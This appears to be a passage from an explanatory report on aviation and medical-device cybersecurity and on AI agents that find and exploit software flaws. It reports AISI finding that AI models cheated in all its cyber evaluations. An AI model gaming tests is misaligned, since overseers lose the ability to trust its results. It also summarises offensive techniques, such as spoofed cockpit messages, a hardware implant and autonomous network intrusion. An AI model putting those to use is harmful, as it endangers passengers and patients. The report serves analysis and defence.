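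The researchers ruled out faulty equipment because the affected aircraft came from two manufacturers, dated from 2004 to 2021, and all behaved the same way. They then estimated where a single stationary transmitter would have to be to explain the alert data. The best estimate was about 890 metres from the centre of an area of restricted airspace near the approach path.

They describe this as "compelling evidence suggesting" that an attack on TCAS in flight had already happened. They give the restricted area a relative likelihood of 94.1%, meaning that it fits the data 94.1% as well as a circle of the same size around the best estimate. This is not a 94.1% chance that the transmitter was there. They also narrowed the search to about 4.3 square kilometres after only two aircraft had received alerts, but that area holds just a third of the estimated probability, so by their own model the transmitter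 was twice as likely to be outside it.

The evidence for one fixed transmitter is better. When the researchers simulated a moving transmitter, the estimated area grew from 5 to 155 square kilometres. The area for Washington was small, as expected from a stationary source.

### Attack or counter-drone equipment?

Senator Ted Cruz gave a different explanation at a Senate hearing on 27 March 2025. He said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone technology near the airport, in the part of the radio spectrum that TCAS uses, despite an FAA warning. FlightGlobal reported that when Cruz asked Chris Rocheleau, the acting head of the FAA, whether this was accurate, Rocheleau answered, "Yes, sir, that is correct." The Secret Service denied any involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

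On 14 April, two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, gave more detail in a letter to the secretaries of transportation and homeland security. They wrote that the FAA had analysed the radio signals and traced the false alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the equipment on condition that it kept to certain frequencies and filtered its signal. It told Congress that the Secret Service had broken those conditions and switched the equipment on without notice. Larsen and Thompson also asked whether the Secret Service had been running a test or responding to a possible drone, so they did not consider the testing account settled.

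The two explanations are partly compatible, since both involve a transmitter on the ground near restricted airspace. Longo, Ratto and colleagues acknowledge that the Secret Service could legally use such a system there, and that some counter-drone systems might in principle create false aircraft to keep others away. They also write that locating a transmitter does not show who ran it or why. They suggest, for example, that a hostile state could place one near a sensitive site to cast suspicion on the US government, but they offer no evidence that anyone did.

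Government equipment is the better-supported explanation. The FAA took its own measurements and identified an operator, while the researchers worked from public data and could only estimate a location. The Secret Service's denial leaves some doubt, and the researchers wrote that neither the FAA nor the US accident investigators had published an official explanation when the paper was finished.

If the equipment did belong to the government, the event was not an attack, but it still undermines CISA's assessment. Crews near a busy airport received false instructions for three hours, presumably without the agency meaning any harm. Someone who did mean harm might be able to cause at least as much disruption. CISA was updating its advisory in response to the paper, according to its authors.

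Pilots' procedures had mixed effects. Breaking off a landing is routine, and tower controllers told crews that they knew of no traffic ahead. But controllers cannot overrule a resolution advisory, so each crew that received one had to react as if the aircraft were real. Telling pilots to ignore suspicious alerts would be dangerous, because they may not be able to see a real collision threat either.

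Training controllers to recognise an attack is a safer idea. *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (2026) describes a half-day course for eight experienced Swedish controllers on false position broadcasts. Eight people are too few to predict how controllers in general would perform. A controller who recognises false signals can warn crews and call for help, but cannot stop the transmitter.

### Text messages between controllers and pilots

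Controller–Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) lets controllers send pilots short standard text messages instead of speaking to them. A message might assign a new altitude or heading, or tell the crew to change radio frequency. Smailes and colleagues explain that CPDLC reduces the load on voice channels, which are extremely busy at peak times. It is also useful over oceans, where voice contact may be limited or unavailable.

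Ziazi, Aleem and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding into the Flight Deck's DMs*, built a false ground station and tested it on Universal Avionics cockpit equipment. Regulators can certify this kind of equipment for aircraft, so the test is more convincing than a simulation. The false station could take over the data link between controller and pilot (CPDLC) and send fake flight instructions. It could also disable CPDLC for every aircraft within radio range. The study won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security conference.

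The study is strong evidence that real equipment accepts false messages. It is harder to say how often a crew would act on one, because they may notice that the instruction makes no sense. The researchers consider the danger greatest when pilots are busy or communications are already poor.

CISA (2026) published an advisory on the CPDLC flaws on 7 August 2026. viry.cz's *CVE-2025-71409*, a Czech page that reproduces CISA's summary, quotes the agency as saying that the flaws "do not constitute an unsafe aircraft condition". But CISA accepted that they can reduce safety margins by adding to workload, delaying important instructions and making crews less aware of their situation.

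That is a reasonable judgement for a crew in voice contact with a controller. Pilots can query a strange instruction by voice, and if CPDLC stops working they return to using voice alone. NVD's *CVE-2025-71410 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, warns that this would increase controllers' workload. Disabling CPDLC for many aircraft at once would return them to the crowded voice channels it was meant to relieve. Over an ocean, voice contact is slower or may be unavailable.

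The official descriptions of the CPDLC and TCAS flaws also use "remote" differently. CISA wrote that nobody could exploit the TCAS flaws remotely, whereas the government database describes an attack on CPDLC as possible "remotely over radio frequency". Both attacks need a transmitter within range. The difference has misled at least one reader, viry.cz, which took the CPDLC score to mean that an attack could come from anywhere on the internet.

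An attacker would need radio equipment and a detailed understanding of CPDLC's complicated message rules. Ziazi and colleagues write that CPDLC has relied mainly on this complexity and obscurity for protection. That is a weak defence because once someone has worked out the rules, possibly with AI's help, others can reuse the work.

### GAO's nine recommendations

On 21 September 2026, GAO published its second aviation cybersecurity report of the year, about radio signals. It covered jamming, which drowns out a genuine signal, and spoofing, which imitates one. GAO found that the FAA had identified these threats but had not finished assessing the risks or how to reduce them.

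Ryan (2026), in *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*, reported that the FAA had not completed a formal risk assessment for seven of the eight systems GAO examined. The agency also had no defined way to detect every kind of interference as it happened. GAO concluded that the FAA "can only investigate incidents after they've been reported."

This gap makes the lack of known attacks less reassuring. In 2020 GAO wrote that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on airliners' computer systems, and its July 2026 report found none on avionics. Without continuous monitoring, a short burst of false signals might never be counted if the crew took it for a malfunction. The Washington alerts became known because they lasted for hours at a closely watched airport.

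GAO also examined two text services, CPDLC and the older ACARS, which carries messages between aircraft and the ground. Both have weaknesses in authentication and encryption. GAO gave the example of a false message cancelling a flight's clearance, which could cause delays or a safety problem. A senator called communications between aircraft and controllers "incredibly insecure", according to Claims Journal's *US Aircraft Communications With FAA 'Incredibly Insecure,' Senator Says* (2026). That is a fair description of messages without authentication, but it exaggerates the danger if it suggests that one false message would normally cause an accident, because pilots and controllers can still check with each other by voice.

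Interference with satellite navigation, by contrast, is already common enough for GAO to map where it is concentrated. Ryan described the crash of an air ambulance in New Mexico on 14 May 2026, which killed two pilots and two flight nurses while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The crew had reported losing GPS and asked controllers for headings, and three other aircraft also lost it. A controller had asked the military to stop jamming before clearing the aircraft for a visual approach. Investigators have not determined the cause, so the accident is not evidence that jamming killed anyone. As in the Washington case, the reported source of the interference was the government.

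Coordination was another weakness. GAO found that the FAA fully met two of eight recommended practices for working with other agencies and partly met the other six. The FAA also had no set procedures for sharing information with companies and other non-federal partners outside existing working groups. Better cooperation could prevent some incidents without new technology. If the House letter is right, the Washington alerts happened because one agency ignored limits it had already agreed on with another.

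GAO made nine recommendations, including continuous monitoring for jamming and spoofing and stronger authentication for both text services. The Department of Transportation agreed with all nine on the FAA's behalf. Monitoring could help much sooner because it needs only receivers and analysts on the ground, while authentication also needs new equipment or software on aircraft. Longo, Ratto and colleagues estimate that their method could have narrowed down the source of the Washington alerts within 40 minutes, using data that receivers already collect. With even a rough location, officials could have asked nearby agencies what they had switched on.

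### An unused connector on the Boeing 737

Messages inside an aircraft can lack authentication too. Researchers at the University of California San Diego and Oberlin College studied the link between two computers on the Boeing 737. One, the flight management computer, handles the route and supplies figures for take-off. Pilots see and enter that information on the other. The link uses a design from 1977 that has no way to authenticate messages, according to Patringenaru (2026) in *Hardware implant exposes new risk in aircraft electronics*.

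In August 2026, the researchers presented work at USENIX Security showing that someone with brief physical access to a parked aircraft could attach a custom-built device to an unused maintenance connector. They estimated that this would take about a minute (Ryan, 2026, *Researchers Demonstrate 60-Second 737 Avionics Attack*). The device could then change the flight plan and the values used to calculate weight, balance and take-off performance, and keep some of the changes off the pilots' display.

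They demonstrated this on a testbed of real 737 parts and software, and later in a Boeing laboratory, but not on an aircraft in operation. Their evidence is still stronger than Santamarta's on the 787, because they could watch how the actual computers responded.

Physical access is the main barrier. The attacker needs a minute at the aircraft, but must first do a great deal of planning and hardware engineering, which few people could do. Airports control who can approach an aircraft, but Patringenaru notes that these controls do not always work. Mechanics and other staff have legitimate access, so background checks and supervision matter as much as fences.

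After CISA's 2019 alert about small aircraft, a company quoted in AOPA's *DHS issues alert on potential avionics vulnerability* dismissed the research as "extremely unlikely hypotheticals". Simpler sabotage is possible, but a hidden device can stay inactive until the aircraft is in use and conceal part of what it does.

Pilots could override a changed route by taking manual control, but they would first have to notice that something was wrong. Other cockpit displays would still show some of the correct information. A wrong turn in cruise gives pilots time to notice, and a controller may also spot it. Wrong take-off figures are more worrying because the crew may have only seconds to realise that the aircraft is not performing as expected. Checking those figures independently before departure therefore protects the aircraft better than relying on pilots to take over later.

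The researchers told Boeing about the vulnerability in 2020, six years before they presented it publicly. Boeing said it had reviewed the designs and connections involved, and that protections in the aircraft and its surroundings "significantly limit the feasibility and risk of real-world attacks." It did not name those protections in its statement, so outsiders cannot judge how well they would work. Stefan Savage of UC San Diego told *Wired*, "I would not sleep on this one," and said the industry should plan a defence.

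Despite Savage's warning, the whole team regularly flies on 737s and expects to continue, according to Aaron Schulman, one of the study's senior authors. They published the study to get the weakness fixed before anyone used it, and they believe it is relevant to other aircraft too.

The simplest defence they propose is to remove or permanently block the unused connector. This would not change the flight software, so it should need far less testing than a software update, and the FAA has already required a similar remedy on the Bombardier jets. Mechanics would still have to visit each of the about 8,000 737s in service. The team also suggests adding software that detects interference and improving the electrical separation between systems.

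Authentication would be the most complete solution because it would protect messages wherever an intruder attached a device. It would be easier to introduce here than on the radio links because the computers inside one aircraft do not have to be compatible with every other airline's. But manufacturers would have to change and recertify the computers at both ends of each connection, so the researchers propose it only as an eventual step.

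## 2023 to 2026: compulsory security review for new medical devices

Building security into a new medical device is much easier than adding it to one already in service. Congress took the first approach in December 2022 by passing Section 524B, which its members often call the PATCH Act. Since 29 March 2023, the law has required manufacturers to do much of what the FDA recommended in its 2014 and 2016 guidance, but only if they apply to market a device after that date.

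### Which devices count

The law applies to "cyber devices". The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines these as devices that contain software their maker installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's current guidance, interprets the second condition broadly. A device meets it if it can reach the internet by any means, even unintentionally. Bluetooth, the magnetic link between an implant and a clinic's programmer, or a USB port used only for servicing is enough. Almost any new infusion pump, patient monitor or pacemaker is therefore a cyber device, even though many pumps and monitors connect only to a hospital's own network. Congress did allow the FDA to exempt types of devices by publishing a list.

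The broad reading suits equipment that stays in use for decades, because a manufacturer can't know in 2026 what a hospital will plug into a spare port in 2040.

### What an application must contain

The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. The FDA recommends that the plan say who is responsible, how often the company will test the device, how long it will take to release a patch, and how quickly the patch can reach devices in use.

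The manufacturer must also have processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security. It must release patches for ordinary flaws on a regular schedule that it can justify, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks, a category from the 2016 guidance. The FDA accepts that a connected thermometer may need less frequent updates than a surgical robot, but warns that an attacker could use a low-risk device to reach other devices.

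Finally, the application must include an SBOM that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software.

The guidance describes the evidence that should support all this, such as a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the device. The FDA wants to know what they tried, how long they spent, what they found and how independent they were of the designers. It also asks manufacturers to consider an attack on many devices at once. If every bedside monitor on a network restarted together, for example, a ward might not have enough staff to watch all the patients.

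The law is less strict about what happens after the sale, with no deadline in days for a patch and no minimum number of years of support. Manufacturers have to make patches available, but hospitals still have to get them installed. Erik Decker told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that a hospital can patch a critical flaw in an ordinary IT system within three days, but may need 30 to 60 days or more for a medical device, if a certified patch exists.

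The SBOM requirement is similarly limited, because the law requires manufacturers to give the list to the FDA but not to hospitals. The FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that manufacturers also keep an up-to-date copy available to users in a format that a computer can search. A hospital that wants to be sure of getting the list should require it in the purchase contract.

Some devices also depend on computers far from the hospital. The law covers a device's "related systems", which the FDA takes to include update servers and other parts that the manufacturer controls. But nobody regulates the cloud companies that may run those systems, according to *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Coley and colleagues, 2026), a MITRE paper for the FDA. The paper cites a ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, which makes radiotherapy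 equipment. The attack affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities.

### How the FDA can refuse an application

The FDA gave manufacturers about six months to adjust. Its transitional policy expired on 1 October 2023, the day the new requirements were due to join the agency's "refuse to accept" checklist (Won and Shapiro, 2023, *It's the Law Now*). Reviewers use this checklist to turn away incomplete applications before they examine the device. Most applications for medium-risk devices now go through an electronic form. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that the agency will put an application on hold if the answers or attachments in the form's cybersecurity section are missing or inaccurate.

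The FDA can still reject a complete application. *From Vulnerability to Violation*, an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, concludes that the agency can now deny authorisation on cybersecurity grounds alone. This matters most for the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Previously, a new device could match an older one with weak security and still be insecure. The FDA now considers threats that have appeared since it authorised the older device. It gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer could not show that the alarms would remain accurate, the FDA would probably reject the application.

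Manufacturers were still making basic mistakes more than two years after the grace period ended. At a meeting in December 2025, FDA officials listed common faults in applications, including incomplete risk assessments, missing or outdated SBOMs and weak penetration testing (Health-ISAC, 2025). The list shows that reviewers were checking the content of applications, but it does not show how many devices became safer as a result.

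The FDA has revised its guidance several times without changing the basic duties. On 27 June 2025, it replaced its 2023 guidance with a version that added a section on cyber devices. On 3 February 2026, it issued another version to match new quality-system rules, which govern how manufacturers design and make devices. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA issued this version under a category meant for minor changes and clarifications. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes it as replacing references to the old quality rules, and NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) found no new technical requirements.

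### When an old device comes under the law

Section 524B does not apply to applications that the FDA received before 29 March 2023, even if the manufacturer builds and sells the device after that date. In 2026, a hospital can therefore buy a newly built pump whose design never went through the compulsory review.

The law therefore only slowly changes what hospitals own. If they replaced one fifteenth of their devices each year, they would have replaced about 25% by early December 2026, 3.7 years after the law took effect. The law would cover a smaller share, because some replacements would be older designs. In April 2025, Decker expected hospitals to need another five to ten years to replace their older devices.

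An older device comes under the law if its manufacturer makes a change that needs a new application. The FDA asks for less evidence when the change is unlikely to affect security:

| Change to a device from before the law | Does section 524B apply? | Security information the FDA expects |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No | None |
| Routine security patch that needs no application | No | None in advance |
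| New material or sterilisation method that needs an application | Yes | A plan for handling flaws, an SBOM and a statement on critical flaws |
| New encryption, connection or update method that needs an application | Yes | Full documentation |

The law gives manufacturers little reason to avoid routine patches, but it could discourage more ambitious improvements. Better encryption or a new way to install updates might greatly improve an old device's security, but if such a change needs an application, the manufacturer has to provide the full documentation. That may mean reconstructing design decisions made fifteen years earlier by people who have since left the company, which the manufacturer can avoid by leaving the device alone.

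Unpatchable devices pose a harder problem. If the supplier of a plastic part for an old pump goes out of business and the replacement material needs FDA approval, the application would bring the pump under a law that requires the manufacturer to offer patches, which this pump cannot accept. Morgan Lewis found no exception for legacy devices in the law and no promise of leniency in the June 2025 guidance. The manufacturer might have to redesign the pump, negotiate with the FDA or stop selling it. Any of these could be better for security than selling the old design for another ten years, but if sales stop, hospitals lose a source of replacements.

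Michelle Jump, whose company helps manufacturers with security testing and FDA applications, gave Congress a more favourable account. She said significant changes were forcing manufacturers to examine older devices critically, so she expected them to find more flaws. Her company earns money from this work, but it also sees what happens inside manufacturers. Both effects are probably real, because a company with a profitable device and an active engineering team has good reason to bring the device up to standard, and one that plans to stop selling it soon has good reason to change as little as possible.

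### Proposals for devices already in hospitals

Under the 2022 law, section 524B does not limit the FDA's existing power to ensure that devices, including those it authorised earlier, are safe and effective. The agency can therefore still warn about an old device or act on a recall. But it usually has to learn of a particular problem first, and these powers do not give it a routine way to review the security of every old device.

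The reviews also depend on having enough specialists. Kevin Fu told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 1 April 2025 that the FDA's device security team had been a "skeleton crew" when he led it. He doubted that the agency could meet its legal duties if two cybersecurity incidents happened at once. The administration was then cutting 3,500 FDA jobs. It said the cuts would not affect device reviewers, but Fu pointed out that the people who handle newly discovered flaws are often not reviewers. Health-ISAC reported that by December the FDA was describing security reviews as a top priority despite "workforce challenges".

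The first recommendation in MITRE's 2023 report on legacy devices was a trial to collect data on which devices hospitals use, whether anyone can patch them, and what it costs to keep or replace them. Al-Faruque reported at the time that the FDA had not decided who should collect the data or where to store them. The data were still missing when the House committee held its hearing more than 16 months later. Morgan Lewis' *Key Messaging from ‘Aging Technology, Emerging Threats’* (2025) described the hearing as largely fact-finding, with no immediate solutions.

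Warning hospitals before support ends is probably the cheapest proposal. The FDA already recommends that manufacturers state the expected end-of-support date, if they know it, and have a process for passing the risk to the user. AgencyIQ's *Key takeaways from FDA's contracted report on legacy medical device cybersecurity* describes a more formal version, an agreement explaining which risks a user would "inherit" with an unsupported device. The FDA had asked for comments on the idea but taken no further action by late 2023. An early warning gives a hospital time to budget for a replacement or isolate the device, but it helps much less if the hospital has no money or security staff.

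Money is the harder problem. MITRE listed several possible sources and incentives:

- Medicare and other insurers could take unsupported devices into account when they pay hospitals.
- Governments or foundations could give grants to hospitals that serve poor or rural areas.
- Cyber insurers could charge more for hospitals that keep unsupported devices.
- A trade-in scheme could pay hospitals to give up old devices, as the US "cash for clunkers" programme did for cars.

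Greg Garcia, who directs a cybersecurity group for the health sector, also asked for a review of whether Medicare's fixed payments cover the cost of keeping devices patched. If they don't, raising them could help for longer than a one-time grant, because patching is a continuing expense.

Wang and Rui's estimate implies that US community hospitals would need to spend about $31 billion more a year to replace all their equipment on schedule. A security programme could cost far less if it concentrated on devices that nobody can patch or isolate, but officials would need the missing inventory to find them. MITRE also warned that an incentive might not cover training, installation and running costs, or might be too small to persuade a hospital to replace a device early.

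A trade-in scheme would also have to take the old devices out of use. Paying a large hospital to replace its pumps would achieve little if someone resold the old ones to a rural clinic.

Leasing would in theory let hospitals return equipment before its software became obsolete, but hospitals mostly prefer to buy because leasing often costs more and gives them less control. Leasing companies also have little incentive to upgrade the hardware. MITRE's idea of modular devices is more promising in the long run. If a scanner's computer were separate from its expensive imaging parts, a hospital could replace only the computer. This would require new designs and efficient ways to show that a new module did not affect the treatment, so it would not help with scanners that hospitals already own.

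In the meantime, hospitals can do more to protect the equipment they have. Decker told Congress that only 55% had adopted the medical device practices in a guide that the government and the health sector wrote together. A law from January 2021 gives hospitals that use the guide some relief if regulators later take action against them. Decker wanted more incentives, especially for small and rural hospitals.

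### A hidden function in a patient monitor

On 30 January 2025, CISA and the FDA published warnings about the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made monitor that displays vital signs such as heartbeat and blood pressure. The FDA's warning also covered a version sold under the Epsimed name. This was the monitor whose missing logs CISA had criticised.

The monitor's software tried to connect to an internet address at a university in Beijing that had no apparent link to Contec. If the connection succeeded, someone at that address could make the monitor download and run unverified files. An attacker might then control the monitor or collect patient data. The FDA knew of no resulting harm, as with its earlier alerts, and advised hospitals and patients on how to reduce the risk.

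CISA called the function a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. Representative Brett Guthrie, who chaired the full House committee, told the hearing he believed it was intentional. He cited a security company's finding that hackers working from the same university had targeted US energy and communications companies in 2018. The finding is a reason for suspicion but weak evidence about the monitor, since thousands of people may use a university's network. Fu had also suspected malice at first, but by the time of the hearing he thought poor engineering was more likely. His view deserves weight because he has studied insecure medical devices since the 2008 defibrillator experiment, and because he changed his mind. The public evidence still does not show what Contec's engineers intended.

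A careless design can endanger patients about as much as a deliberate backdoor, because it can give an outsider as much control. But the designers' intent affects whether a security review would catch the problem. The FDA now asks manufacturers to describe all of a device's external connections and to analyse the finished software. An honest manufacturer would probably find such a function while preparing an application, but a dishonest one could omit it from the application, and the FDA relies heavily on evidence from manufacturers. Independent testing would protect better against deliberate concealment. Fu told Congress that the United States still lacked a large national facility for such tests, nine years after he had first raised the issue with the committee.

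The FDA had cleared the monitor in 2011, and The HIPAA Journal wrote that the function went unnoticed for more than 13 years. Christian Dameff told the same hearing that nobody knew how many of the monitors were in US hospitals or where they were. Without that count, the FDA could not work out what share of the monitors hospitals had made safe.

Dameff also asked Congress to protect the researchers who find such flaws. US copyright law restricts getting around software locks, and security researchers rely on temporary exemptions to examine medical devices. He wanted Congress to make the exemptions permanent, which would cost very little and would help with old devices as well as new ones.

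### A recall and a whistleblower

A recall can also cover software that never touches a patient, such as Intelerad's IntelePACS, which stores medical images and displays them to doctors. Yesil (2026) reported on 9 November, in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, that a flaw could let an attacker take over an administrator's session, change or delete patients' images, and lock out legitimate users. The recall was Class II, the FDA's middle category. A deleted image would usually cause a delay, but an altered one could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

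Hospitals could keep using the software, but Intelerad told them to limit who could reach the system while it developed patches. Until the patches were ready, the recall offered only this compensating control, which depended on each hospital's staff, as it had with the Contec monitor. Unlike Contec, Intelerad was preparing a fix that hospitals could eventually install.

The US government can also take legal action over poor security in products it has paid for. The False Claims Act lets it recover money from companies that obtained payment through false statements, and lets whistleblowers start a case. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, settled such a case in 2025. According to Morgan Lewis, a whistleblower alleged that the company had ignored vulnerabilities in its products and that this led to misleading statements in federal grants and contracts. The settlement does not prove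 the allegations. The FDA had warned laboratories in June 2022 about a software flaw in several Illumina machines.

The case relied on the FDA's older quality rules, not on section 524B, so similar claims could cover devices from before March 2023. Morgan Lewis expects the new law to make such cases easier, because manufacturers now make explicit statements to the FDA about security. A manufacturer that does not maintain the security processes required by section 524B now also commits an offence under federal law. The threat of a lawsuit may persuade companies to fix flaws sooner, but a settlement does not itself fix any device, and the False Claims Act applies only where federal money is involved.

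### Europe's medical device rules

The European Union made security part of its main medical device law before the United States did. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including for information security, and to set minimum security measures for the networks on which a device will run. For most devices that carry more than a low risk, a private certification company called a notified body checks the evidence, whereas in the United States the FDA does this.

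In Europe, manufacturers can keep selling many devices certified under the previous rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type, but only if they do not significantly change the design or purpose. As in the United States, a manufacturer can therefore avoid a full review by leaving an old device mostly as it is. EU guidance reduces this problem by generally not treating a security update as a significant change.

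The EU's newer Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most products with digital parts, including a duty to handle vulnerabilities during a stated support period. Its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. It excludes medical devices covered by the Medical Device Regulation and aviation products certified under the EU's aviation safety law, because both have their own rules. Manufacturers of pumps and flight computers therefore avoid overlapping requirements, but they are also not bound by the Act's more explicit rules on support. The Act could still help them indirectly, because it covers many of the separately sold operating systems and other components that they build into their products.

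## 2016 to 2026: AI agents that find and exploit software flaws

American and European rules both let a manufacturer keep selling an old design if it changes little. Few people have had the skill and time to look for flaws in such designs, and that has been their one informal protection. Software has gradually taken over parts of that search since 2016, and it improved very quickly in 2026.

### Contests with planted flaws

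In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Without human help, seven computers had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, patch them and attack their rivals' copies. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human teams and came last. The programs in DARPA's contest ran on a much simplified operating system made for the event, so the contest showed that a machine could do all three tasks, but not that it could do them on real products.

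In DARPA's successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Most of the entrants' systems combined older techniques with language models. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

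Google had meanwhile tried its Big Sleep agent on software in everyday use. In November 2024 it announced that the agent had found a memory-handling flaw in SQLite, a small database used in a huge number of apps and devices. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. By August 2025 Google had reported 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found.

These projects were mostly about finding and fixing flaws. AI models were still poor at writing exploits.

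### Claude Mythos Preview

That changed with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's protections, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a user's computer.

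Many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found had survived for ten or twenty years in code that experts had checked repeatedly. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let a remote attacker crash the computer. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Years of use without trouble are therefore weak evidence that a device's software has no serious flaws.

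The results on already public flaws matter more for devices that get patches late. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but until recently a skilled researcher needed days or weeks to develop an exploit from it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many embedded systems use. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and succeeded in exploiting more than half of them. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. An exploit that arrives on day 5 instead of day 200, as in the earlier example, is now realistic for well-known software.

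All of those exploits required an attacker who could already run programs on the computer. Mythos Preview also found Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not managed to exploit any of them, because the kernel has several layers of defence. A device designed before such defences were common may not have them.

Human experts could not keep up with the model's findings. They checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating 89% of the time, but by April developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Developers have worked much faster since. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

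This is good for computers that receive the fixes. But a device manufacturer with 20 Linux-based products would have to make 20,000 assessments a month if a thousand fixes were published each month, though it could dismiss many at once. If a device cannot be patched, each published fix only helps attackers find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues advise owners of critical legacy systems to plan now for a serious flaw in software that nobody supports any more.

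They expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will be able to remove flaws before releasing new code. That argument is reasonable for new products, but fixing new code does little to protect someone with a fifteen-year-old device whose code is finished.

### AISI's two simulated networks

An attacker usually has to do much more than exploit one flaw. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built two simulated networks to test whether a model could carry out a long series of steps by itself. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the corporate attack, and later raised the estimate to 20. In both simulations, the model starts with access to the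 network.

AISI tested seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026. It limited each run to a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, a gain that an attacker can buy without knowing more about hacking.

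The industrial network was much harder for them. The latest models in that study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and none got past the third. Mythos Preview also failed to finish it in April, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the network's ordinary office-type computers, so its failure was poor evidence that it could not handle industrial equipment. The next month, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model completed the industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts.

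| Tested | Model | Corporate network, 32 steps | Industrial network, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Best models released by February | Best run reached 22 steps | Average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

An attacker can improve on a success rate of 3 in 10 by running the software repeatedly. If attempts were independent and nobody interfered, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 83%.

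Defenders might interfere with an attack on a real network, but AISI says that its two networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The networks also contained flaws that AISI had planted for the models to find. The results are good evidence about small, weakly defended networks. Many hospital networks are also weakly defended, but they are far larger.

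Cheating is another reason to treat the scores with caution. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may reflect shortcuts rather than the skill being tested.

AISI does not appear to have published an industrial-network result for any model that has beaten Mythos Preview's 3 in 10. The best evidence for newer models comes from a harder corporate network.

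### A better-defended network

AISI spent five months building this network, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many recommended security practices, and the network contains no planted route for an attacker. AISI reported on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed.

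Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed their own hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built tools they needed, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

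Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, lists the test's limitations. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse and one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These are substantial advantages, and a security team that noticed the intruder during those 15 hours might have stopped it.

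In some ways, however, the test was harder than a hospital would be, because Zero Energy had no old equipment and no real users making mistakes. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concluded that the progress of such models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

The result matters for medical devices, even though the network contained none, because the most common compensating control for an unpatchable device is to isolate it on the network. That isolation depends on ordinary computers and accounts to keep intruders away from the device. An AI cyber agent that can get past those computers and accounts may not need expertise in medical devices to reach one, though it would still need a way to misuse it.

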